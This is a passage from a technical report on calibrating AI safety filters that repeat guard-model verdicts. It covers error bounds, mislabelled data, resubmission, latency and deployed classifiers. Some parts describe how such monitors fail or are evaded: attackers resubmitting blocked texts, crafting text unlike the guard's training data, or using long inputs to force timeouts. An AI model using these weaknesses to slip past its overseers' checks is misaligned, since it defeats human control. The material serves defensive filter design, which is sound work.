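The correct threshold is the one that exactly a share α of harmless texts would exceed, so each calibration maximum falls below it with probability 1 − α. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least k of the n maxima fall below the correct one, and k is set so that this happens with probability at most δ. The false-block rate is therefore at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Tong and colleagues had already used this bound for classifiers that give one score per case. The minimum of 299 harmless texts applies here too, and the second half of the data must contain that many by itself.

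If the likelihood ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give a valid threshold of 1/α with no labelled texts. An estimated ratio can be too high, which leads to extra false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues compared four rules on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with false alarms limited to 40%:

| Rule | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
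| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The rule based on Ville's inequality exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets, while the e-valuator stayed within it on all six. A few hundred labelled runs were enough for this, though results were noisier with 100. But several of the limits tested were very loose for a filter, and a 1% limit needs more data.

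This step is still necessary when the probabilities are accurate. An operator can apply an example from Sadhuka and colleagues to misses. Suppose 99% of texts have a 0.5% probability of being harmful and the other 1% have a 50% probability. A filter that allows every text below 1% would miss about half of all harmful texts, because so many texts are in the low-risk group.

### What calibration does about shared error

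The e-valuator's classifiers learn from whole sequences of verdicts, so unlike the ordinary SPRT, they don't count every flag as new evidence. If harmless texts that get one flag usually get a second, the second flag raises M_t only slightly, as in the earlier example with varying flag probabilities.

The threshold also reflects the guard model's consistent mistakes. If the model flags harmless crime stories on every run, and the calibration set includes some, their high maxima raise the threshold. This keeps false blocks within the limit but doesn't help the model tell crime stories from harmful texts. If well over 1% of harmless texts are flagged on every run up to the cap, the filter can't block even unanimously flagged texts and still meet a 1% target, so it has to send them elsewhere.

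Repeated verdicts on one text allow a simpler estimate than the one Sadhuka and colleagues use. Every run uses the same text, so only the number of flags matters, not their order. For each number of flags after t runs, the operator can divide the share of harmful texts with that count by the share of harmless texts with it. Eight runs give only nine possible counts. Some will be rare, but a fitted curve such as a beta distribution can smooth their estimates.

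The guarantee covers only the procedure that produced the maxima. If an operator calibrates with a cap of four verdicts and then raises it to eight, the false-block rate can exceed the limit. The guard model's version, prompt and temperature must also match those used in calibration, as must the way the filter treats failed runs. Saving every verdict up to the longest cap under consideration lets the operator test shorter rules without new runs, as long as the analysis corrects for the number of rules.

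An operator can calibrate the threshold for allowing a text in the same way, using the minimum of M_t on harmful texts. Using both thresholds keeps both error limits valid, because allowing some texts early can only reduce false blocks and blocking some early can only reduce misses. The operator escalates texts that are still undecided at the cap. To have 95% confidence that both limits hold, the operator can set δ to 2.5% for each, which raises the minimum sample to 368 harmless texts for a 1% false-block rate and 72 harmful texts for a 5% miss rate.

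### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set limits on errors without a model of how the data arise. One of them, conformal risk control, needs fewer examples than the binomial bound but gives a weaker guarantee. Let R(λ) be the share of the n harmless calibration texts that the filter would block at threshold λ. The operator picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

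(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This amounts to adding one imaginary text to the calibration set and counting it as a false block. *CORA* (2026) uses the method to limit harmful actions by agents that operate a phone. Its proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration texts and the new text were equally likely to come in any order.

To see why this works, suppose the operator could add the new text to the calibration set and choose the loosest threshold that blocks at most a share α of all n + 1 harmless texts. The new text is as likely as any other to be among those blocked, so its chance of a false block is at most α. In practice, the operator can't see the new text in advance and counts it as blocked, which gives a threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold never adds false blocks, so the limit still holds.

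For a 1% target, the two methods tolerate the following numbers of false blocks in the calibration set:

| Harmless texts | Binomial bound, 95% confidence | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | too few texts | 0 |
| 299 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 99 |

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 texts and a continuous score, the true false-block rate would exceed 1% for 37% of calibration sets and 2% for 14% of them. With 1,000 texts, it would still exceed 1% nearly half the time, but 1.5% only about 7% of the time. An operator who sets thresholds for many separate filters may accept this, since the errors average out across them. With only one filter and one calibration set, the binomial bound is safer unless the set is large.

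### Watching a text as it grows

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether the e-valuator's learned likelihood ratio justifies its added complexity. They compared it with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set that threshold in two ways, by conformal risk control and by a high-probability bound similar to the binomial one. They also ran the e-valuator with both the 1/α threshold and the calibrated threshold. All four monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

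| Dataset | What the monitor watches | Source of the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral 7B (26% correct) | A model trained to score reasoning steps |
| FineHarm | Single answers, token by token | A small classifier trained on this dataset |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which people try to draw out harmful answers | Llama Guard's probability of "safe" for the conversation so far |

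False alarm rates stayed within their limits except on Mistral's solutions, where the e-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues found the same weakness in estimated ratios.

The monitor that caught the most unsafe sequences varied by dataset. The calibrated e-valuator did best on Red Teaming, and the single thresholds did best on FineHarm. On MATH, the calibrated e-valuator and the single threshold with the high-probability bound performed about equally. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers with the classifier trained for FineHarm, but below 80% with Llama Guard on Red Teaming. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, replacing the step-scoring model on MATH with Mistral's own token probabilities cut the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to around 50%.

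The single thresholds raised alarms earlier on all three datasets, and on MATH they did so about halfway through the sequence. This comparison includes only the unsafe sequences that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in the sequence will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite. In their experiments, a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught fewer failing runs than the e-valuator and usually took longer. At a 40% limit on HotpotQA, for example, it needed 4.3 steps on average, compared with the e-valuator's 3.2. The two studies used different agents and scoring models. One plausible explanation is that combining several steps helps a weak score more than a good one, which already contains most of what the earlier steps could add.

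In both studies, the text or series of actions grows between scores, so each new score reflects content the earlier ones could not. Repeated verdicts on a prompt all concern the same text. The single threshold's success therefore doesn't carry over to yes/no verdicts, where a single threshold would mean blocking a text as soon as any run flags it. In the running example, that rule blocks 52% of harmless texts within seven runs. A single threshold could work better on a graded score, but repeated readings of the same text would still add less information than new text does.

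The same calibration methods work for a growing answer and for repeated verdicts on a finished one. They require the labelled texts to be exchangeable with future ones but make no assumption about how the scores within a sequence are related, so the sample sizes are the same in both settings. In both settings, one can also choose to control either false alarms or misses. Schirmer and colleagues write that the e-valuator can limit only false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses limits misses instead.

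*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* comes closest to a guard model's situation, because its method samples answers to one fixed question. The method ranks the answers by frequency and uses n labelled questions to estimate how often the most frequent answer is acceptable. The estimate is the number of acceptable cases divided by n + 1. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of truthfulness. An operator could calculate this estimate for a guard model's majority verdict, preferably separately for harmful and harmless texts.

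### Wrong labels

Every guarantee so far assumes that the labels are correct. This is often doubtful for safety data, particularly for the contested texts where repeated sampling is most useful. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset that were difficult for a set of classifiers. The new labels matched the original ones on only 72% of prompts. Agreement among the annotators was also imperfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports changing 14.7% of labels in the BeaverTails dataset and 14.4% in ToxicChat, each time with the unanimous agreement of three human auditors. That audit concentrated on texts that the paper's own model had flagged against the existing label, so it would have found few errors in the other direction.

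Harmful texts labelled "harmless" make a filter too lenient. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with normally distributed scores in which 15% of the calibration class is mislabelled. The threshold is set to allow 5% false alarms but actually allows only 0.6%, and the classifier detects 30% of the other class instead of 64%. At a 1% target, far fewer labelling errors are enough to cause trouble. If 2% of the "harmless" texts were really harmful, the SPRT in the running example would fail calibration because it would appear to block 2.3% of harmless texts, although it really blocks 0.43%.

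Yao and colleagues correct for this by loosening the threshold based on a cautiously low estimate of how many labels are wrong. Using a best estimate instead can push the error rate above its limit. They assume that mislabelled texts are typical of their true class, but labelling errors in safety data tend to fall on difficult texts.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous for the false-block limit. If annotators label harmless crime stories as harmful, those stories are missing from the harmless half of the calibration set. The threshold is then too low, and the filter can block many such stories while appearing to stay within the limit.

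Having a language model label the calibration set would be cheap but risky. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification*, a judge model that evaluated each answer once approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect ones, and repeating the evaluations would not have removed its bias. A small set of human labels is more useful than a larger set of automatic ones, at least for texts on which the guard model's verdicts vary.

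### Changes after calibration

A policy change alters which texts count as harmful, so the operator has to relabel the calibration set before setting a new threshold. The new threshold may still not be enough, because it can only move the cut-off along the guard model's existing ranking of texts, and the new policy may require a different ranking. *FlexGuard* (2026) found that existing moderation models performed substantially worse when the policy's strictness changed, even when each level of strictness had its own tuned threshold.

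Traffic can also change while the policy stays the same. Suppose a computer-security course starts using the chatbot and its questions make up 5% of harmless traffic. If the filter blocks a fifth of them, they add one percentage point to the false-block rate, even though the guard model hasn't changed. *ShiftGuard* states that such guarantees cover an average error rate in one fixed population, not individual cases or arbitrary changes in the data.

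Morandi recommended recalibrating a subject area when the share of debates that reach agreement moves by more than five percentage points, but had not yet run this procedure in production at industrial scale. An operator can track the shares of texts that the filter blocks, allows and escalates in the same way, without any labels. A filter that normally blocks 1–2% of traffic needs a much tighter limit than five points. These shares can stay constant while the errors change, for instance if false blocks rise as harmful requests fall. To detect that, the operator has to label a fresh random sample of traffic from time to time, including texts the filter allowed.

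Attackers are a harder problem because they deliberately choose texts unlike those the guard model catches. This mainly threatens the limit on misses, because the limit on false blocks depends only on harmless texts, whose writers usually have no reason to adapt to the filter. A calibration set of known attacks can support a statement such as "the filter misses at most 5% of attacks like these", but a new kind of attack may get through every time. The operator can keep the estimate current by adding new attacks to the set as they are discovered, but this can't guarantee that the filter will catch the next one.

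## From one request to resubmissions and whole traffic

The error rates so far describe one test of one text. In the running example, the SPRT blocks 0.43% of harmless texts and allows 4.4% of harmful ones. An operator may also want to know how many of a day's blocks are justified, how often a regular user is wrongly blocked, or what happens when someone resubmits a blocked text. The answers can vary widely even when the two error rates stay the same.

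### How many blocked requests are harmful

Suppose the filter screens a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. It blocks 956 of the 1,000 harmful requests and about 4,300 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 18% of the blocked requests are harmful. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, and α′ and β′ are the filter's actual error rates, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

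π(1 − β′) / (π(1 − β′) + (1 − π)α′).

| Harmful requests | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

If 1 in 1,000 texts is harmful, three flags in a row multiply the odds of harm by 512, but the probability of harm is still only 34%.

The running example represents contested texts, so it overstates false blocks on ordinary traffic. If only a tenth of harmless requests were contested and the guard model never flagged the rest, 69% of blocked requests would be harmful.

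*StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that go rogue, does this calculation for a language-model judge. The judge catches 95.4% of rogue behaviour and has a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Because 8.1% of the test cases are rogue, about 60% of its alerts are correct. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% would be.

### Requests, conversations and users

The more harmless requests a user sends, the more likely it is that at least one will be falsely blocked. If each of n such requests is blocked independently with probability α′, the probability of at least one false block is 1 − (1 − α′)^n.

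| Unit | Harmless requests | Chance of at least one false block |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 | 0.43% |
| A long conversation | 20 | 8% |
| A regular user's month | 100 | 35% |
| A day's traffic | 1,000,000 | practically certain |

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes the same point about monitors for AI agents. A false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 40% for a task with ten independent checks. Without the independence assumption, the rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and testing more individual checks would not narrow that range.

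A user's requests are probably not independent, because they tend to resemble one another. A crime writer may be falsely blocked every day while most users never are. To measure the rate per user, the operator has to count each user, with all their requests, as one calibration example. The minimum of 299 harmless examples for a 1% target then means 299 users, however many requests each one sent.

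Even calibrating on the right unit may not be enough. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read data containing hidden instructions, and treated ten attempts at the same task as one case. For two of the monitors, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases raised them in 18.7% and 20.0%, because the calibration cases did not match the test cases.

### Submitting the same text again

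If every submission of a harmful text gets a fresh test with a 4.4% chance of passing, the chance that it passes at least once in k submissions is 1 − 0.956^k. This is 13% for three submissions, 36% for ten and 59% for 20.

These figures assume that every harmful text has the same chance of passing, but flag probabilities vary between texts. Suppose 90% of harmful texts pass 1% of the time and the other 10% pass 35% of the time. The average is still 4.4%, but only 18% of texts pass at least once in ten submissions. If the filter made the same decision on a given text every time, the share that pass at least once would stay at 4.4%. The 36% figure is the worst case for an average miss rate of 4.4%.

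An operator can reduce this risk in three ways:

- Limit the number of times a user can submit the same text.
- Store the first decision and apply it to every later submission.
- Keep the evidence, so that a new submission continues the old test instead of starting another.

The next table compares them for the running example.

| Rule | Harmful text passes at least once in ten submissions | Harmless text blocked by chance |
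|---|---|---|
| Fresh test each time | 36% | Passes on the next try 99.6% of the time |
| Limit of three submissions | 13% | Passes on the next try 99.6% of the time |
| Stored decision | 4.4% | Stays blocked until someone reviews it |
| Evidence kept | at most 4.5% | Passes after enough further "safe" verdicts |

When the guard model blocks a harmless text by chance, the limit on submissions does little harm because the user can try again. The limit mainly hurts users whose harmless texts the model flags on most runs.

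Keeping the evidence works because a blocked text starts its next submission with a likelihood ratio of at least 95, and the filter allows it only if later verdicts bring the ratio down to about 1/20. By Ville's inequality, this happens to a blocked harmful text with probability at most 0.05%, however often the user submits it. A harmless text blocked after three flags in four verdicts needs at least six more verdicts before the filter allows it, compared with two for a new text. The operator also has to discard old evidence whenever the guard model or the policy changes.

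### Why a stored decision preserves a chance error

Storing the first decision removes the randomness from later submissions but not from the first one. Suppose 10,000 people submit the same harmless text. If the filter tests each submission afresh, it blocks about 43 of them, and those people can try again. If it reuses a stored decision, there is a 99.57% chance that it blocks nobody and a 0.43% chance that it blocks all 10,000. The average number blocked is the same, but a wrong decision now affects everyone who submits the text, and resubmitting doesn't correct it. A harmful text that passes by chance also stays allowed.

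Storing only the blocks is worse for popular harmless texts, because each submission is another chance of a permanent block. After 1,000 submissions, there is a 99% chance that the filter has blocked the text.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, described a case of a stored error. Meta had wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a bank of images that its systems remove automatically. The board reported that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the board. A human reviewer made the original mistake, but a chance error by a guard model would persist in the same way. The board recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger a new review of the stored decision. Meta responded that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find such errors.

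An operator can also require stronger evidence before storing a block. With a required likelihood ratio of 10,000, a block takes five straight flags instead of three, and chance errors affect at most one harmless text in 10,000.

### Evidence about an account

Some providers also count flags across different requests from the same account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that OpenAI warns an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels and ends its access if they continue, usually after seven days. If the organisation supplies an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can block a single user instead, but it cannot currently reverse such a block. Anthropic's *safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings for API customers are based on violations across the whole account.

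A fixed threshold on the number of flags is unfair to heavy users. If each harmless request had an independent 0.43% chance of a false block, a user sending 200 requests a week would get three or more false blocks about 6% of the time, and one sending 1,000 would do so 80% of the time. The threshold should therefore rise with the number of requests. This adjustment doesn't protect users such as the crime writer, whose false blocks share a cause. Counting each of those blocks as independent evidence is the same error as applying the ordinary SPRT to repeated verdicts on one text.

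Account-level measures can also slow down unrelated work. In June 2026, an OpenAI help page warned that many risky cybersecurity or biology requests could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, whatever its subject. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned this. But in November, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still said that users could temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passed a threshold, and that the system might flag legitimate security work.

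Appeals give only a rough idea of how often such decisions are wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. That 11% is not a guard model's false-positive rate, because most banned users did not appeal and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful text, such as an unsupported location.

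### Controlling errors over a stream of requests

An operator who tests a million texts a day can set a limit on one of three quantities:

- the chance of a false block for each harmless request, which is the α used so far
- the chance of even one false block in the whole stream
- the false discovery rate, which is the average share of selected texts that are harmless

To keep the chance of any error across a million harmless requests at 1%, the operator can limit the chance of error on each request to 0.01/1,000,000. The likelihood ratio then has to reach 100 million, which takes nine straight flags. If the guard model consistently flags even a few harmless texts, no number of flags is enough to meet this limit.

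Controlling the false discovery rate allows some errors as long as most selections are correct. In the base-rate example, 18% of blocked requests were harmful, so about 82% of the filter's selections were false. The operator has to control this rate online, deciding on each text before seeing later ones.

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose an algorithm called e-LOND for this. The operator chooses a target rate F and, before any texts arrive, a weight γ_t for each position t in the stream. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to at most 1. If the filter has already selected D texts when text t arrives, it calculates

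a_t = F · γ_t · (D + 1)

and selects the text if its e-value E_t is at least 1/a_t. The value of an e-process when the filter stops sampling is an e-value, so the operator can combine e-LOND with any stopping rule for the verdicts on each text.

We can prove this by bounding how much each harmless text adds to the false share. If the filter selects a harmless text t, then E_t · a_t is at least 1 and the total number of selections is at least D + 1. The text therefore adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share, and 1/(D + 1) is at most F · γ_t · E_t. Since E_t averages at most 1, summing over all harmless texts gives an average false share of at most F.

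This argument does not require different texts to be independent, which matters when many users submit similar texts on the same day. Older methods often require independence. LORD, for example, uses part of an error budget on each test and regains some with each discovery, but *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) notes that LORD's guarantee is proven for independent p-values. e-LOND still needs valid e-values, so its guarantee fails if the guard model flags harmless texts more often than the likelihood ratio assumes.

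For a million texts with equal weights and a 20% target, the first selection needs a likelihood ratio of five million, which takes eight straight flags. Each selection lowers the threshold for the next, and after about 150, five straight flags are enough. The method therefore misses many harmful texts early in the day. With a cap of eight verdicts, only 17% of harmful texts would reach the initial threshold.

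*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives procedures that select everything e-LOND does and sometimes more. The computation per decision for one of them grows with the square of the number of texts so far, which is impractical for heavy traffic, but for another it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

The false discovery rate suits a human review queue, where each false selection wastes a reviewer's time. Xu and Ramdas recommend it for choosing candidates for closer study, as such a queue does. At one minute per text, reviewing the roughly 5,250 texts blocked each day in the base-rate example would take about 88 hours, mostly spent on harmless texts.

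For automatic blocking, a limit per request is better because it protects each harmless user regardless of what others send. If attackers sent 100,000 harmful texts and the filter caught them all, a 20% false discovery rate would permit 25,000 false blocks, while the per-request limit would stay the same. A limit on the chance of any error makes sense for a few severe decisions, such as permanent bans.

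### What repeated-sampling evaluations found

Two groups of experiments repeatedly sampled chatbots' answers and found failures that a single run would often miss. Both measured the chatbots, not the guard model.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. A judge model labelled three answers per prompt at temperature zero in a shallow test, and 100 per prompt in a deep one. Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the shallow test, but failed in 19.5% and 7.8% of runs in the deep test.

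Sampling depth alone can't explain this gap. Three runs per prompt give a noisier estimate of the average failure rate than 100 do, but not a systematically lower one. Since a failed run loses at least half a point, a score of 0.978 means that at most 4.4% of runs failed. The two tests probably differed in something else, such as how they scored the answers. The comparison between models also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, the rates were 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, whose other failures were mostly incoherent text.

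Extra runs help find prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of showing no failures in three runs, but only a 0.6% chance in 100 runs. In a companion paper, Broadwater reports that 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures in three runs, and that estimates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 runs.

Larsen found that 18–28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across 20 runs at four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of the 20 on 92.5% of prompts, three runs on 95.1% and ten runs on 97.8%. But a prompt that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 counts as a refusal, so the majority label can hide rare failures. The instability was concentrated in certain subjects, with the majority label covering fewer than 16 of the 20 runs for 89% of copyright prompts but for none of the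 15 self-harm prompts.

Broadwater estimates incidents in deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which gives about 19,500 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This estimate applies only if every query resembles the test prompts, which came from a benchmark of risky requests. If one request in 1,000 resembles them, the estimate falls to about 20 per 100,000, before any guard model has screened the requests.

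## Cost and latency in deployed filters

The average number of verdicts predicts a filter's cost well but predicts how long the user waits poorly. The wait depends on whether the verdicts run sequentially or in parallel, and on how long the slowest one takes.

### Where the time goes in one call

A call first waits for a free place on the server. The guard model then processes the policy and the text in one pass, called prefill. A reasoning guard writes a chain of thought next. Finally, the guard generates its verdict, and the server sends it back.

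When a guard model generates a chain of reasoning, that generation takes most of the time. The reasoning guard that Na timed took a median of 10.1 seconds per verdict on a single GPU, while a guard that produces its verdict in one forward pass took 68 milliseconds.

When a guard model gives its verdict without a chain of thought, reading the input is the slowest step. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard that Uber runs on the inputs and outputs of its customer-facing AI agents. It writes a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of the tokens it reads are instructions and policy that all requests share, so the server can process them once and reuse the result. The median call took 19–25 milliseconds, not counting the network or the rest of the application. Repeated sampling benefits even more from this reuse, because every run on a given text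 reads the same input. After the first run, almost all the computation goes to generating the reasoning.

Moving data between machines can take longer than running the model. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a fast check on an ordinary processor takes 39 milliseconds. Unclear texts then go to a model on a specialised chip, which adds 29 milliseconds for the transfer and 22 for running the model. Only seven of 130 test queries needed this second step, so the average latency was 42 milliseconds.

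Queueing delays appear only under load. As the load on Uber's guard rose from 5 to 50 calls a second, the median latency hardly changed, but the 99th-percentile latency rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 milliseconds at 30 calls a second. A filter that sampled this guard seven times per text would exceed 30 calls a second at five texts a second. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* sent each guard one request at a time, so its average latencies exclude queueing.

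### Why the average hides the slow cases

One fast guard, *Reflex-Guard* (2026), answers half of its requests within 41 milliseconds and averages 53, but one request in 100 takes more than 326. Repeated sampling can make this tail much longer. A sequential test adds up the delays of all its calls, and a few texts need many calls. A parallel batch has to wait for its slowest call. If round r starts b calls with delays T₁ to T_b, the total delay is

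D = Σ max(T₁, …, T_b), summed over the rounds.

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) uses a similar formula for an image guard that checks many rules in parallel. The paper concludes that extra rules add little latency, but this holds only if the calls take similar amounts of time.

Suppose a verdict from a reasoning guard takes one second, except that one in 20 takes three. For the harmless text in the running example, the delays are:

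| Rule | Verdicts | Average delay | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT, one at a time, cap of eight | 2.7 | 3.0 s | 7 s | 9 s |
| Four at once, then three if needed | 4.1 | 1.4 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Seven at once, wait for all | 7 | 1.6 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Seven at once, act when four agree | 7 | 1.0 s | 1 s | 1 s |

The SPRT needs the fewest verdicts on average but has by far the worst tail latency. It stops after two verdicts for most harmless texts, but 5.5% need seven or eight, which takes at least seven seconds.

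In the last row, the operator acts as soon as four verdicts agree, and the delay exceeds one second for only 0.8% of harmless texts. This rule is faster on average than a single call, which takes 1.1 seconds, because one slow run can no longer delay the decision. The same rule cuts the two-batch average to 1.2 seconds but does not change its percentiles.

These figures assume that slow calls are independent. On an overloaded server, all seven calls may be slow together, and sending seven adds to the overload. Parallel runs add little latency when the server has spare capacity. For example, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard that checks answers token by token, takes only 6.7% longer on an idle processor to process one token from each of 64 answers than one token from a single answer.

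Another remedy for slow calls is to send a duplicate when the original is late and use whichever finishes first. In a Google database benchmark described in *The tail at scale*, this cut the 99.9th-percentile delay from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds with 2% more requests. Unlike a database, a reasoning guard may return a different answer each time, so taking the first to finish would favour whichever verdict needs less reasoning. Giving both copies the same random seed largely avoids this.

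### When time runs out

A filter with a deadline needs a rule for texts that are still undecided, and that rule can matter more than the test. If the SPRT above has to answer within five seconds, about 9% of harmless texts and 20% of harmful ones are still undecided at the deadline. Blocking them all raises the false-block rate to about 9%, while allowing them all raises the miss rate to about 24%. With seven parallel verdicts and a two-second deadline, the corresponding rates are about 1% and at most 7%.

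If the deadline arrives before the test finishes, the filter can do better by using the verdicts it already has, for instance by blocking only if the score is positive, as in the capped test. The operator then has to recalculate the error rates, because the deadline caps the number of verdicts, and that cap varies from text to text.

Allowing texts at a timeout also lets attackers pass the filter by slowing the guard enough, most obviously with long inputs. Uber limits the length of the prompts its guard accepts and rejects longer ones, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the model. Blocking texts at a timeout prevents this attack, but a guard outage then takes down the whole chatbot.

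A third option is to hold the text for another reviewer. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a research system for clinical screening that draws verdicts until one label is clearly the most common. If the budget runs out first, the system escalates the case instead of forcing a label. This suits cases that can wait for a specialist. At a timeout, a chatbot could sensibly block or hold the text where a miss could be severe, such as weapons questions, and otherwise allow it and finish the check afterwards.

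### What deployed systems do

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, are models trained on synthetic examples to catch attempts to get around Claude's safety training. They added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. According to Anthropic's announcement, the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

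Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Its first stage is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the internal activations that Claude computes anyway while writing. The probe screens all traffic at almost no cost and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The paper compares four designs:

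| Design | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One large classifier reading prompt and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

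The last row comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, which the system scored without acting on its decisions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, so the saving in refusals is much less well established than the saving in compute.

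In the third design, the cascade's first classifier cost about a third as much per text as the second, but it accounted for 77% of the total cost because it read every text and passed on only about 10% of them. Likewise, resampling every text once doubles the cost, while sampling six extra verdicts on 5% of texts adds 30%.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (29 October 2025) announced two open reasoning guards that take the developer's policy as input. They are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner review it. Safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than the open models.

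Uber's guard checks each request once before the agent sees it and each answer once before the user sees it, with no second stage. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production.

None of the three companies describes drawing a second verdict from the same model on the same text, and no other operator of a deployed filter appears to have documented this. When Anthropic and OpenAI check a doubtful text further, they use a different model. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason that fits the evidence on shared errors. On attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

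### Getting more from one verdict

A filter's budget can go toward a better single verdict instead of repeated ones. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed current guards in batches of eight and scored them on public benchmarks using F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Guard model | Reasoning | Milliseconds per text | F1, requests | F1, responses |
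|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 29 | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, lenient setting | None | 64 | 83.7% | 79.1% |
| WildGuard | None | 74 | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written | 792 | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| RealGuard 8B | Hidden | 57 | 82.8% | 81.6% |

Seven verdicts from GuardReasoner would take nearly 100 times as much processing as one from RealGuard, which is slightly more accurate to begin with.

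RealGuard saves this time by feeding its last internal state back in as the next input instead of writing out its reasoning. After each update, it calculates the probability that its reasoning is complete. It stops when this exceeds 0.7, or after six updates, and then writes the verdict. The 8B model averages 1.6 updates per text. A separate small model can write an explanation afterwards if an auditor asks for one.

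This is a stopping rule inside a single call, but it doesn't limit either error rate, and it doesn't always stop sooner on easier text. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, the 3B version averaged 4.1 updates although one was enough. Resampling would add little, because neither the hidden reasoning nor the verdict involves random sampling.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same models to give labels without any reasoning, and these versions scored 1.2 to 2.1 points lower on average. This is some evidence against Na's view that reasoning adds nothing, but it comes from one training run per model size, and the gain came without a written chain of reasoning.

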